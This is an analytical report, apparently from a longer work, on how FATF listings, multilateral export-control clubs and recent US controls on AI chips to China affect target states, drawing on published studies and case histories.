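| Kida and Paetzold | Capital flows of 89 countries each quarter, 2000–2017 | Inflows lower by 7.6% of GDP |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Bank liabilities, portfolio investment, direct investment and World Bank aid, 2000–2020 | No statistically significant change in any of the four |
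| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank transactions, capital flows and currency trading | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

These percentages measure different things. If banks mainly refuse small customers, a 10% fall in the number of payments may mean a much smaller fall in their value. The two estimates given as shares of GDP can be compared more directly. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, listing would cost $1.9 billion of foreign money in a quarter by Kida and Paetzold's estimate, and $325 million to $650 million by Lagarda and Verastegui's.

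Timing explains part of that difference. Kida and Paetzold measured flows in the few quarters around a listing and found a sharp drop followed by a rebound, which they think may reflect investors overreacting before they knew how others would respond. A short, deep fall looks large over a few quarters but almost disappears in an average over several years. Their estimate may also include the effects of other troubles, because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and such countries are prone to sudden losses of foreign money anyway. They tried to remove these effects with the lasso, which can only account for factors that have been measured. This statistical method searches many possible explanations, such as interest rates and growth, and keeps the most predictive ones.

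Morse's result depended on a small sample from which most listed countries were missing. Her model included seven control variables and dropped every country-quarter in which any of them was missing, which left only 10 of the 47 listed countries and 656 of 3,288 observations. When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the controls but kept the same 656 observations, the estimate barely changed. Without the controls, they could also include most of the missing countries. With 2,680 observations, the estimated fall in bank liabilities shrank to less than 3% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They also found Morse's original figure implausibly large, since the median fall in bank liabilities during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was about 10%.

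The older statistical method can also miss a real effect because it compares newly listed countries with ones already listed. In an invented case, FATF lists country A in 2012, and A then loses 5% of its foreign lending every year. FATF lists country B in 2015, and B loses 5% that year. Because both countries lose 5% in 2015, using A as the comparison for B would suggest that listing had no effect on B. Case-Ruchala and Nance therefore switched to a newer method that compares each listed country only with countries that FATF never listed. They again found no significant effect.

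The lack of a significant effect does not rule out a real one, however. For quarterly bank liabilities, Case-Ruchala and Nance's best estimate with the newer method was a fall of about 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to a 26% rise, which easily includes Morse's estimate of a 15% fall. The method also treats countries as permanently listed once they have been on the list, although many leave after a few years. This would dilute the estimate of any harm that fades. Case-Ruchala and Nance claim only that the evidence does not justify belief in a systematic effect.

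Lagarda and Verastegui add a reason why studies could miss real harm. An evaluation takes months and much of what it finds is public before FATF decides, so banks may pull back early. Annual data then show a slow decline with no obvious break at the listing. They looked for a sudden change in flows at the publication date, using short windows on either side, and found a drop in inflows of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Most of the harm fell on emerging economies that were open to trade and foreign capital. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss, probably because it costs a bank money to reopen a relationship after closing an account. This is hard to reconcile with the quick rebound that Kida and Paetzold found. The method also assumes that nothing else important happened to the country in the same weeks.

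Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate is the most believable of the five, because they measured the announcement's effect separately from that of the evaluation before it, and because a modest loss is compatible with most of the other findings. Collin and colleagues' result supports this, since payments fell only in the direction that foreign banks control. So for most listed countries, the penalty is probably real but much smaller than the 7.6% that officials often quote.

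Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed seven people in the industry to find out why the penalty is not larger. Banks screen customers against dozens or hundreds of lists, from sanctions registers to corruption rankings, and these often contradict each other. They also buy detailed files on individual customers from specialist companies. A country's place on FATF's list adds little to a file that traces the business relationships linking an exiled dictator to a particular house. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, publishes a questionnaire with 107 questions for vetting correspondent banks. Nine of the questions mention FATF, but none is about the lists. Seven interviews is a small sample, but the questionnaire is good evidence that large banks do not consider the lists essential.

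### Why governments comply anyway

Morse also found that listed countries were quicker than others to make terrorist financing a crime in the form FATF requires. She attributes this to market enforcement, in which investors avoid listed countries and governments change their laws to win them back. She found that bankers and officials in the Philippines and Thailand pushed for reform because they feared the list. The political scientist Jason Sharman quotes an official for whom the prospect of a listing concentrated minds "like 'a gun to the head'".

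Pakistan shows that FATF pressure can affect enforcement as well as legislation. FATF grey-listed it in June 2018, partly because armed groups were raising money there. Parliament then passed more than a dozen laws. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a court sentenced Hafiz Saeed to five and a half years in prison on terrorist financing charges. Saeed founded Lashkar-e-Taiba, which India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and Pakistan had detained and released him several times before. FATF took Pakistan off the list in October 2022. The timing of the conviction strongly suggests that FATF pressure contributed to it. It is less clear that Pakistan's attitude to such groups had changed, because it had already been on the grey list from 2012 to 2015.

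Selection complicates Morse's finding about laws, much as it did for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government gets onto the grey list by promising to carry out an action plan, which usually begins with new laws. Some of the faster lawmaking among listed countries therefore results from the procedure, regardless of how banks respond. Governments that refuse to promise anything go on the blacklist or negotiate longer. Christer Pursiainen found that a country's general attachment to multilateral norms explains more of the change than the lists do.

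Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that the lists change what governments do, but think the threat behind them is mostly a "rational myth". Sociologists use the term for procedures that people trust because they look technical and sensible, without checking whether they work. FATF has a handbook of nearly 200 pages, trained evaluators and published criteria, so finance ministers assume that a listing must be expensive. They hire consultants, pass laws and lobby to get off the list, and other governments see their alarm and conclude that the danger is real. Case-Ruchala and Nance compare FATF to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, which other governments treat as a powerful cartel though it has little control over prices.

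In the joining condition set out earlier, *A + B + pS > V*, this means that a government acts on the loss it expects, not the loss it would actually suffer. A coalition might welcome that, since a threat that works by reputation takes no money or effort to carry out. But such a threat is also vulnerable, because a finance ministry that had read the statistical studies might decide to ignore the list. So far few governments seem to have done so. The evidence for modest losses also suggests that their fear is exaggerated but not baseless. The average loss can be small even when a country with only a handful of correspondent banks suffers a severe one, and a minister cannot know beforehand how severe his own country's loss will be.

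### Good laws, little money recovered

FATF's own reviews show that countries have done much better at passing laws than at making them work. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had adequately put its Recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012. But nearly all the countries it had assessed scored low or moderate for effectiveness at keeping dirty money out of banks and other businesses. The gap is widest in the poorest countries. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries earned the lowest rating.

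The Philippines satisfied FATF for years with a money-laundering law that did not cover casinos, an obvious gap. FATF had removed the country from its first blacklist in 2005. In February 2016 hackers stole $81 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, moved it to a bank in Manila, and sent most of it through casinos and gambling brokers, where investigators lost track of it. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean with taking part in the theft. The Philippines extended its law to casinos in 2017.

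Authorities everywhere are estimated to seize only a small share of criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seize less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the money laundered through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, found that between 2010 and 2014 its members froze or seized about 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1%. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, estimated in 2020 that the share recovered worldwide was nearer to 0.1%, and calculated that businesses spend over a hundred times as much on compliance as the authorities recover.

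All three figures divide a fairly well-known amount by a guess, because nobody knows how much money criminals make. Seizures also miss any crime that the rules deter, because it leaves no record, as with the seven quiet states in the earlier example. If banks ask hard questions, launderers have to charge more, and some frauds may no longer be worth committing. But if deterrence were strong, the trade in tools for hiding money would probably shrink, or at least the sellers would become more careful.

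In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman tested this directly by posing as consultants and sending more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. FATF requires such firms to establish who their customers are, because a company with an untraceable owner is one of the easiest ways to hide money. Among the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. In some emails the supposed client mentioned FATF's rules and asked to avoid them. This made no significant difference to how many firms complied.

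The same experiment contains some evidence in favour of listing. Firms in tax havens asked for identification much more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Several of these havens, including the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, were on the blacklist of 2000, and they depend on foreign banks. The havens may have had other reasons to clean up, including pressure over tax. Still, one would expect this pattern if the threat of listing works on places that face it. The United States has never faced that threat, although FATF's evaluators gave its rules on company ownership the lowest possible grade in 2016. Congress passed a law in 2021 that made companies report their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026, which is due to be published in December.

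Even a country that follows the rules may be too slow to catch fraudsters. Thomson gave the example of Thailand, where stolen money can leave the financial system three to five minutes after it leaves the victim's account. Victims take an average of 20 hours to realise what has happened. FATF is now changing how it treats the poorest countries, partly because an action plan achieves little where a government has few trained investigators. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that members agreed in October to tailored assessments, which put the most effective reforms first.

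### The three states on the blacklist

Iran has been on FATF's lists since the late 2000s. It agreed to an action plan in 2016, after the nuclear deal, and FATF suspended its call for countermeasures. Hardliners in Tehran then held up the necessary laws for years, and FATF restored the countermeasures in full in February 2020. One dispute is over the law on terrorist financing, which exempted groups that fight foreign occupation. The government funds several such groups, including Hezbollah in Lebanon, so complying would mean giving up part of its foreign policy. Complying would also bring little reward, because American secondary sanctions keep most foreign banks away from Iran whatever FATF does. In October 2026 FATF was still calling on Iran to make terrorist financing a crime.

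Myanmar was the last country to leave the first blacklist, and FATF put it on the present one in October 2022, the year after a military coup. Its border regions have since become a centre for scam compounds, guarded sites where gangs force trafficked workers to defraud people online. Militias, some of them allied with the army, control much of the territory where the compounds stand, so even a government that wanted to comply could not easily close them. The ruling generals also have more urgent concerns than their FATF listing. National Law Review reports that FATF will consider countermeasures if Myanmar has made no further progress by February 2027.

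FATF's countermeasures can do little more to North Korea, which had few foreign banking links even before UN sanctions cut most of them. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, which they can move without a correspondent bank, but to spend the money they have to exchange it for ordinary currency through brokers and trading platforms in other countries. FATF extended its rules to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019, and many governments have been slow to apply them. In October 2026 its members agreed to review countries with large cryptocurrency sectors, with results due in June and October 2027. Those countries, unlike North Korea, have banks that need access to dollars, so threatening to list them may limit North Korea's income more than any further FATF action against North Korea itself.

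## Can supplier countries keep a technology from states outside their club?

An FATF listing puts pressure only on a government that cares about its banks. Refusing to sell equipment works even against a government that ignores threats, because it cannot install a machine that nobody will sell it. Since 1949, countries that make sensitive equipment have formed clubs to agree on what to withhold and from whom.

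### How the clubs work

Members of a supplier club first agree on a list of controlled goods, described by properties that a customs officer or engineer can measure. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, for example, includes maraging steel, an alloy used in centrifuge rotors, but only above a stated strength. Each member writes the list into its own law, so a company needs a licence to export anything on it. Officials ask who the buyer is and what the goods are for, and they may demand a signed promise about how the goods will be used. Many governments can also block an unlisted item if they suspect it will end up in a weapon.

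A buyer turned away by one member can try another, so members tell each other about refusals. Suppose Germany blocks the sale of a vacuum pump to a trading company in Dubai because it suspects that the real customer is a weapons laboratory. Germany notifies the other members. When the company orders the same pump from a Swiss firm, Swiss officials see the notice and consult Germany before deciding whether to allow the sale. Without this "no undercut" rule, the strictest member would lose the sale and the laboratory would still get its pump.

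| Club | Members | What it controls | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | 17 at the end | Arms, nuclear goods and industrial technology for communist countries | Unanimity, including on exceptions for single sales |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | 48, including Russia and China | Nuclear material, reactors, enrichment equipment, related dual-use goods | Consensus on rules; each member licenses its own sales |
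| Australia Group, since 1985 | 42 states and the EU; neither Russia nor China | Ingredients, germs and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | The same |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, since 1987 | 35, including Russia | Missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and their parts | The same |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42, including Russia | Conventional arms and dual-use goods such as electronics, sensors and machine tools | The same, with weaker rules on undercutting |

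Most of these clubs began after a failure. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main nuclear exporters met the next year to tighten their export terms. The Australia Group formed after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Western firms had legally sold many of the ingredients for those weapons.

None of the four current clubs is based on a treaty, and none has inspectors or a court. Their members also cannot veto each other's sales, as CoCom members could when one of them wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a member may sell what another has refused to sell, and usually only has to inform the others afterwards.

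### When does denial work?

Supplier countries can best deny a technology to outsiders when they make nearly all of the world's supply, the alternatives made elsewhere are poor, and they can trace the goods after sale. A power reactor meets these conditions fairly well, since its few suppliers know where it is and can withhold fuel and spare parts. Cheap microchips are much harder to control because they pass through several distributors and are small enough to mail in an envelope.

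A hypothetical case shows what happens when the first two conditions fail. A government builds missiles that cost $1 million each and contain 100 chips, which it buys from coalition firms at $10 apiece. The coalition bans the sale. If nobody else makes a suitable chip, missile production stops when the government's stockpile of chips runs out. But suppose one outside company can make an equivalent for $12. As the only seller, it can charge much more than that, perhaps $40, which is 300% above the old price. The chips for one missile then cost $4,000 instead of $1,000, which raises the cost of the missile by only 0.3%, and the extra money goes to the outside company. If a second outside company starts selling, competition pushes the price back towards $12.

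A similar calculation applies to smuggling. If a smuggler pays $10 for a coalition chip and the authorities seize a share *s* of his shipments, he breaks even at a price of *10 / (1 − s)*, which is $12.50 if they seize a fifth and $20 if they seize half. A buyer willing to pay $40 will keep buying until the authorities seize more than three quarters of the shipments.

The quantity a buyer needs also matters. A factory that needs a million chips a year has to keep smuggling them in, whereas one machine tool can last for decades. If officials stop nine of every ten attempts to smuggle such a machine, a buyer who tries ten times still has a 65% chance of getting at least one.

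### CoCom and the Soviet Union

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, worked from Paris with no founding treaty and, for most of its life, little publicity. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and eventually Australia. The allies often disagreed. Western Europe wanted more trade with the East than Washington did, and the members cut their lists of controlled goods heavily in 1954 and 1958.

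CoCom was well placed to deny the Soviet bloc advanced electronics because its members made almost all of the world's supply. In 1985 the CIA found that Soviet copies of Intel and Motorola processors appeared about five years after the originals. Making substitutes at home was also expensive. In October 1989 East Germany's chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, reported that the country's microelectronics cost several times the world price and needed subsidies of more than 3 billion marks a year.

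CoCom was only partly responsible for that gap. Soviet planners had chosen to copy foreign chips, which guaranteed that they would lag behind, and central planning produced poor goods even in industries that were not under embargo. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about a large Soviet programme to buy or steal Western technology. They showed how much was getting past the controls and how much effort the Soviet Union had to put into getting it. The controls also hurt the West. A panel of the US National Academies estimated in 1987 that they were costing the American economy about $9 billion a year.

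CoCom's best-known failure began in 1982, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, began delivering four huge milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. The machines could cut metal along nine axes at once, which helps a shipyard make smooth, quiet propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. CoCom banned such sales, so the exporters described the machines as a simpler model on the licence application. Hitori Kumagai, an employee of the trading company that had helped arrange the deal, wrote to CoCom about the scheme in December 1985. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial, and the affair became public only in 1987.

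American officials said that the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect, and that regaining the advantage would cost billions of dollars. That probably exaggerates the sale's effect. Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived, partly because an American naval officer, John Walker, had been selling the Soviet Union secrets that revealed how easily the US Navy could track them. The sale shows that a licence system can do little when an exporter lies and officials do not inspect the goods. CoCom had no power to punish either company, but Congress barred the US government from buying Toshiba products for three years, and Japan increased its penalties and hired more licensing staff.

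CoCom lost its target when the Soviet Union collapsed. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, governments wanted to make it easier for Russia to buy high technology, and the 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993. CoCom closed in March 1994, and its atomic energy list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### The Khan network

Pakistan's programme was a harder test because its buyers knew the control lists and sought goods the lists left out. A. Q. Khan had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European uranium enrichment company, and took home its centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that supplied the parts. His agents bought components instead of finished centrifuges. In 1978 a British company legally sold them inverters, which regulate the speed of a centrifuge's motor, because Britain did not yet control them. Britain added inverters to its list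 later that year after a member of parliament asked about the order. Nuclear suppliers did not agree on a common list of dual-use goods until 1992, after inspectors had discovered how much of Iraq's equipment had come from Western firms.

By the 1980s Khan had a network of suppliers and middlemen and more old centrifuge parts than Pakistan needed, and he began selling to other countries. In 1987 Iran received drawings and sample parts from the network at a meeting in Dubai, and in the mid-1990s it bought components for about 500 machines. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, said North Korea got nearly two dozen centrifuges. Libya placed the largest order. It received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, ordered components for 10,000 of a better model, and obtained drawings of a warhead.

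The network made these goods in places where the clubs had little or no control. A factory in Malaysia produced centrifuge parts, and a company in Dubai forwarded them under false descriptions. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group or had a modern export control law. But membership did not always prevent such work. Workshops in Turkey made motors, and a South African firm built the piping for Libya's plant, though both countries were members. Each government saw at most an order for a few metal parts.

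American and British intelligence broke up the network after it went undetected by the licence system for years. They had recruited people inside it, reportedly including members of a Swiss family of engineers. In October 2003 they had the ship BBC China diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya had already been discussing disarmament in secret. It announced that December that it would disarm, then handed over its equipment and records that exposed its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, but Khan spent five years under house arrest.

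Export controls still had some effect on the buyers. Iran first enriched uranium in a full cascade, a group of linked centrifuges, in April 2006, 19 years after its first purchase. How much of that delay the controls caused is uncertain, because Iran also had few experienced engineers and received worn or faulty parts. Libya never got a production plant running. North Korea, however, showed visiting American scientists a hall with some 2,000 centrifuges in 2010, so closing the network did not remove the knowledge that buyers had already gained from it.

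In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports that could help terrorists or other private groups get weapons of mass destruction. That extended the clubs' basic duty to countries outside them. Many of these countries were slow to act, and Malaysia passed its export control law only in 2010.

### Battlefield electronics for Russia

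After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition including the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan banned exports of many goods to Russia. The American rules also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The fifty types of product that matter most to the weapons industry, called the Common High Priority items, range from processors to bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Direct sales soon collapsed. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, estimates that the embargo reduced the EU's own exports of the high-priority goods to Russia by 93%.

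Researchers disagree more about whether Russia bought the same goods elsewhere. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a quarterly study by an institute of the Kyiv School of Economics, find that Russia's total imports of the 50 products fell by more than half in value and have not returned to pre-war levels, although its arms factories need more of them. China supplied 25 to 30% of them before the war and now supplies about 75%. Other research finds far more recovery. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) reported that imports of battlefield goods had returned to near their pre-invasion level. Lefebvre (2026), in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, concludes that total imports of the goods under EU bans soon exceeded their pre-invasion level. He also finds that for nearly two thirds of the strategic products, extra purchases elsewhere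 more than replaced what Russia had lost.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Lefebvre's total covers more than 2,100 products, including luxury goods, while the Kyiv study covers 50. His two-thirds figure counts products regardless of their value, so large losses in a few expensive products could still bring down the total. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, and the Kyiv tracker adds up what its trading partners report selling to it. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) warn in an earlier edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that this method misses some smuggling and that China and Hong Kong seem to report less than they sell. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of these goods in 2023, reports nothing. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than half.

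Ito finds that EU exports of all sanctioned goods to Russia fell by $20.2 billion in 2022, and that countries friendly to Russia offset about half of that fall. In 2023 they offset almost all of the EU's reduction. But Ito compares each year with the one before, so the 2023 figure may cover only that year's further fall, and much of the 2022 shortfall may have remained.

Averages also hide large differences between products. In 2021 Russia bought most of its integrated circuits, the items of highest concern, from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month. Purchases jumped to $63 million in December, just before the invasion, which looks like stockpiling. Risinger and colleagues find that Hong Kong is now the largest supplier but has barely replaced the Dutch sales alone, and some of what it sells is probably Western. Bearings and optical parts come from many countries, and Russia seems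 to have lost little of that supply. Imports of computer-controlled machine tools have grown because Chinese firms replaced the Western ones. These results fit the conditions for denial well, since the controls had the most effect on goods that the coalition dominated.

The price evidence resembles the invented missile factory example. Chinese sellers charge Russia about 300% more than their other customers for the 50 strategic products, or roughly four times the price, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price stayed below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently. Lefebvre compares what each country charged Russia for a product with what it charged everyone else, before and after the invasion. He finds that Russia's relative price was up by more than 20% in 2023 for imports generally and 40% for the 50 strategic products.

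Lefebvre's method gives the better estimate of what the sanctions themselves cost Russia because it removes price gaps that existed before the war. Russia already paid Chinese sellers a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better models. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no causal claim, and their result depends on how they combine very different goods. Lefebvre also tested why prices rose and found that transport and insurance added only about 3%. Prices rose most for products that many countries had once sold to Russia but only a few still did, which suggests that the remaining sellers raised their margins because they had less competition.

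He concludes that sanctions work through circumvention, because it makes the goods more expensive. That is reasonable for the cost to the economy. If Russia spends as much as before on the 50 products and pays 40% more for each one, it gets about 29% fewer of them. But a weapons maker will pay a great deal for a part that is a tiny share of a missile's cost, and Ukrainian investigators still regularly find Western components in Russian weapons. Re: Russia (2024) reported that the United States was the producer country for about a quarter of the $8.77 billion of military goods Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023.

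### Closing the routes

Goods made in the coalition reach Russia mostly through countries that do not enforce the coalition's rules. Germany's ifo Institute found that 36% of the sanctioned European military goods still entering Russia passed through Turkey, 23% through China, 16% through Hong Kong and 10% through the United Arab Emirates, according to osna.fm's *EU Military Goods Still Reach Russia via Third Countries, Study Finds*. These figures cover only European goods, and most of Russia's replacement supply now comes from companies that China, not the coalition, controls. Ito finds only limited evidence that goods the EU sold to friendly countries went on to Russia.

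Enforcement has measurably reduced the European part of the trade. Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* that the bans raised the cost of trade by only 19%, about as much as if smugglers lost one shipment in six. After governments closed gaps in the rules and pressed intermediary countries in early 2024, exports fell to 8% of their pre-war level.

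India's trade changed even faster. In 2023 it sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of one group of the 50 products, which includes electronic components and cameras. An American executive order of December 2023 threatened foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry, and in July 2024 the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks directly. Monthly sales reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. The timing strongly suggests that the warning worked, although sales rose for a month after it. China has stayed in the trade despite the same threat. Chinese banks have become more cautious, but Beijing does not accept the coalition's rules, and sanctioning a major Chinese bank would hurt the coalition's own companies.

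The EU has relied on targeting particular countries and firms. In April 2026 it used its anti-circumvention tool for the first time, three years after adopting it, to ban exports of computer-controlled machine tools and certain radios to Kyrgyzstan, as Ropes & Gray's *The EU's 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia* explains. Later that year it sanctioned almost 1,600 people and entities linked to Russia's arms industry and its supply chains, the most it has ever listed at once, according to *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Blacklisting firms one by one is slow because a trader can register a new company in days.

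### When the target is a member

CoCom's target had no say in its decisions, but Russia has belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement from the start. The arrangement changes its lists and admits members only by consensus, so Russia can block either. Members report the sales to non-members that they refuse, so the reporting rules do not cover sales to Russia. A CSIS analysis summarised by WorldECR (2024) also criticised the arrangement for holding only one plenary meeting a year.

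Russia has used its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement as it did in the Security Council. It blocked several proposed additions to the control list, according to SIPRI. It is also keeping Montenegro out even though the country meets the conditions for membership, according to a Montenegrin government document reported in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members still updated the lists that year.

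Other members have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. In September 2024 the United States announced controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment, and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that introduced equivalent rules. Britain, Japan, Canada and several EU states had adopted similar national controls. A year later the European Commission added such items and advanced computing chips to the EU's common list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). American and European officials have also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", a club with the same members except Russia.

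These smaller groups can act faster and keep their plans from the target, but countries that copy a list into national law at different times, or with different thresholds, leave gaps that a buyer can use in the meantime. Smaller supplier countries also have less reason to follow rules they had no part in writing. Excluding Russia does nothing to restrain suppliers that were already outside the regime, such as China, which has never belonged to Wassenaar and is now the most important seller of most of the goods that Russia's arms factories need.

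## Have controls on AI chips held China back?

China sells Russia most of the electronics that Russian arms factories need, but it cannot yet make enough of the processors that train and run the best AI models. Companies train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it gives good answers, which takes thousands of linked chips weeks or months. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of those chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best of them from China, and four other governments have helped, some more willingly than others. CoCom tried something similar against the Soviet Union, but China is a much bigger buyer and a far more capable manufacturer than the Soviet Union was.

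### Who holds the chokepoints?

At several stages of making an AI chip, at most three companies can do the work. American firms dominate design. Nvidia and AMD lay out their circuits with software mostly from two other American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia and AMD don't own factories, so they send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes roughly nine tenths of the world's most advanced processors.

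TSMC in turn depends on a Dutch company, ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Each machine costs $250 million and has more than 100,000 parts, according to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). The light source comes from a San Diego factory, which gives the US government some legal power over ASML.

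South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment, much of it from Tokyo Electron, and most of the light-sensitive chemicals that lithography requires.

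The coalition therefore has few rivals and its products have poor substitutes, two of the conditions under which denial works best. Tracing the chips after sale is harder. Nvidia sells to some customers directly, but many chips pass through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Under American law, Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller later does with the chips unless it knew the reseller meant to divert them, though it may not deliberately avoid finding out.

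### Four years of rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the American export rules. Its controls on AI chips have changed direction several times.

| Date | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them | Nvidia designed chips for China just below the limits |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits; rules extended to the Middle East and to Chinese firms' foreign offices | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
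| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, including some made abroad | Chinese firms had already built up stocks |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing (the AI Diffusion Rule) and checks on foundries, the factories that make other companies' designs | In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce worldwide licensing |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Washington reversed it in July |
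| December 2025 | Permission to sell the stronger H200, for a 25% fee | Washington approved many chips and Nvidia delivered few |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access; licences for five more countries | Companies have until February 2027 to comply |

The 2022 limits depended on both a chip's speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia complied by slowing the exchange, and sold the resulting H800 legally in China for most of 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security switched to total processing performance (TPP), which is harder to design around. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is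 about 15,800. The Bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the controls on chipmaking equipment in the same month.

The December 2024 rule relied heavily on the foreign direct product rule, which Washington also uses to control foreign-made goods bound for Russia. The December rule created or revised 16 categories of controlled goods and widened the range of foreign-made items that need an American licence, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) followed a month later. TSMC had unwittingly made processor parts that ended up in AI chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, after another firm ordered them. Foundries must now presume that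 an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is meant for a data centre, and so needs a licence, unless they show otherwise.

The interim final rule of 16 November 2026 took effect three days later, with public comments open until January. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely routes to China, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. They also need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that they know rents out a total of more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 750 H100s, the same figure The Vanguard USA (2026) reports, and little more than a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3.

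Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions, so the rule's main effect is not yet visible. The Bureau has also added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to its trade blacklist. Investigators had spent more than two years examining whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies.

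### Licensed chips that hardly arrived

China can get AI computing power by buying chips under licence, receiving diverted ones, renting chips in other countries, or making its own. The approved sales are large. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. These were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Chinese companies had sought 3.4 million, about four times as many.

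Approval permits a company to ship chips, but few shipments have followed. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Entries in the released records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia says that the licences set strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

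Beijing was probably part of the reason. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and reportedly told large companies to stop buying another chip it made for China. The Chinese government wants its firms to buy from Huawei and has little interest in a supply that Washington can stop at any time.

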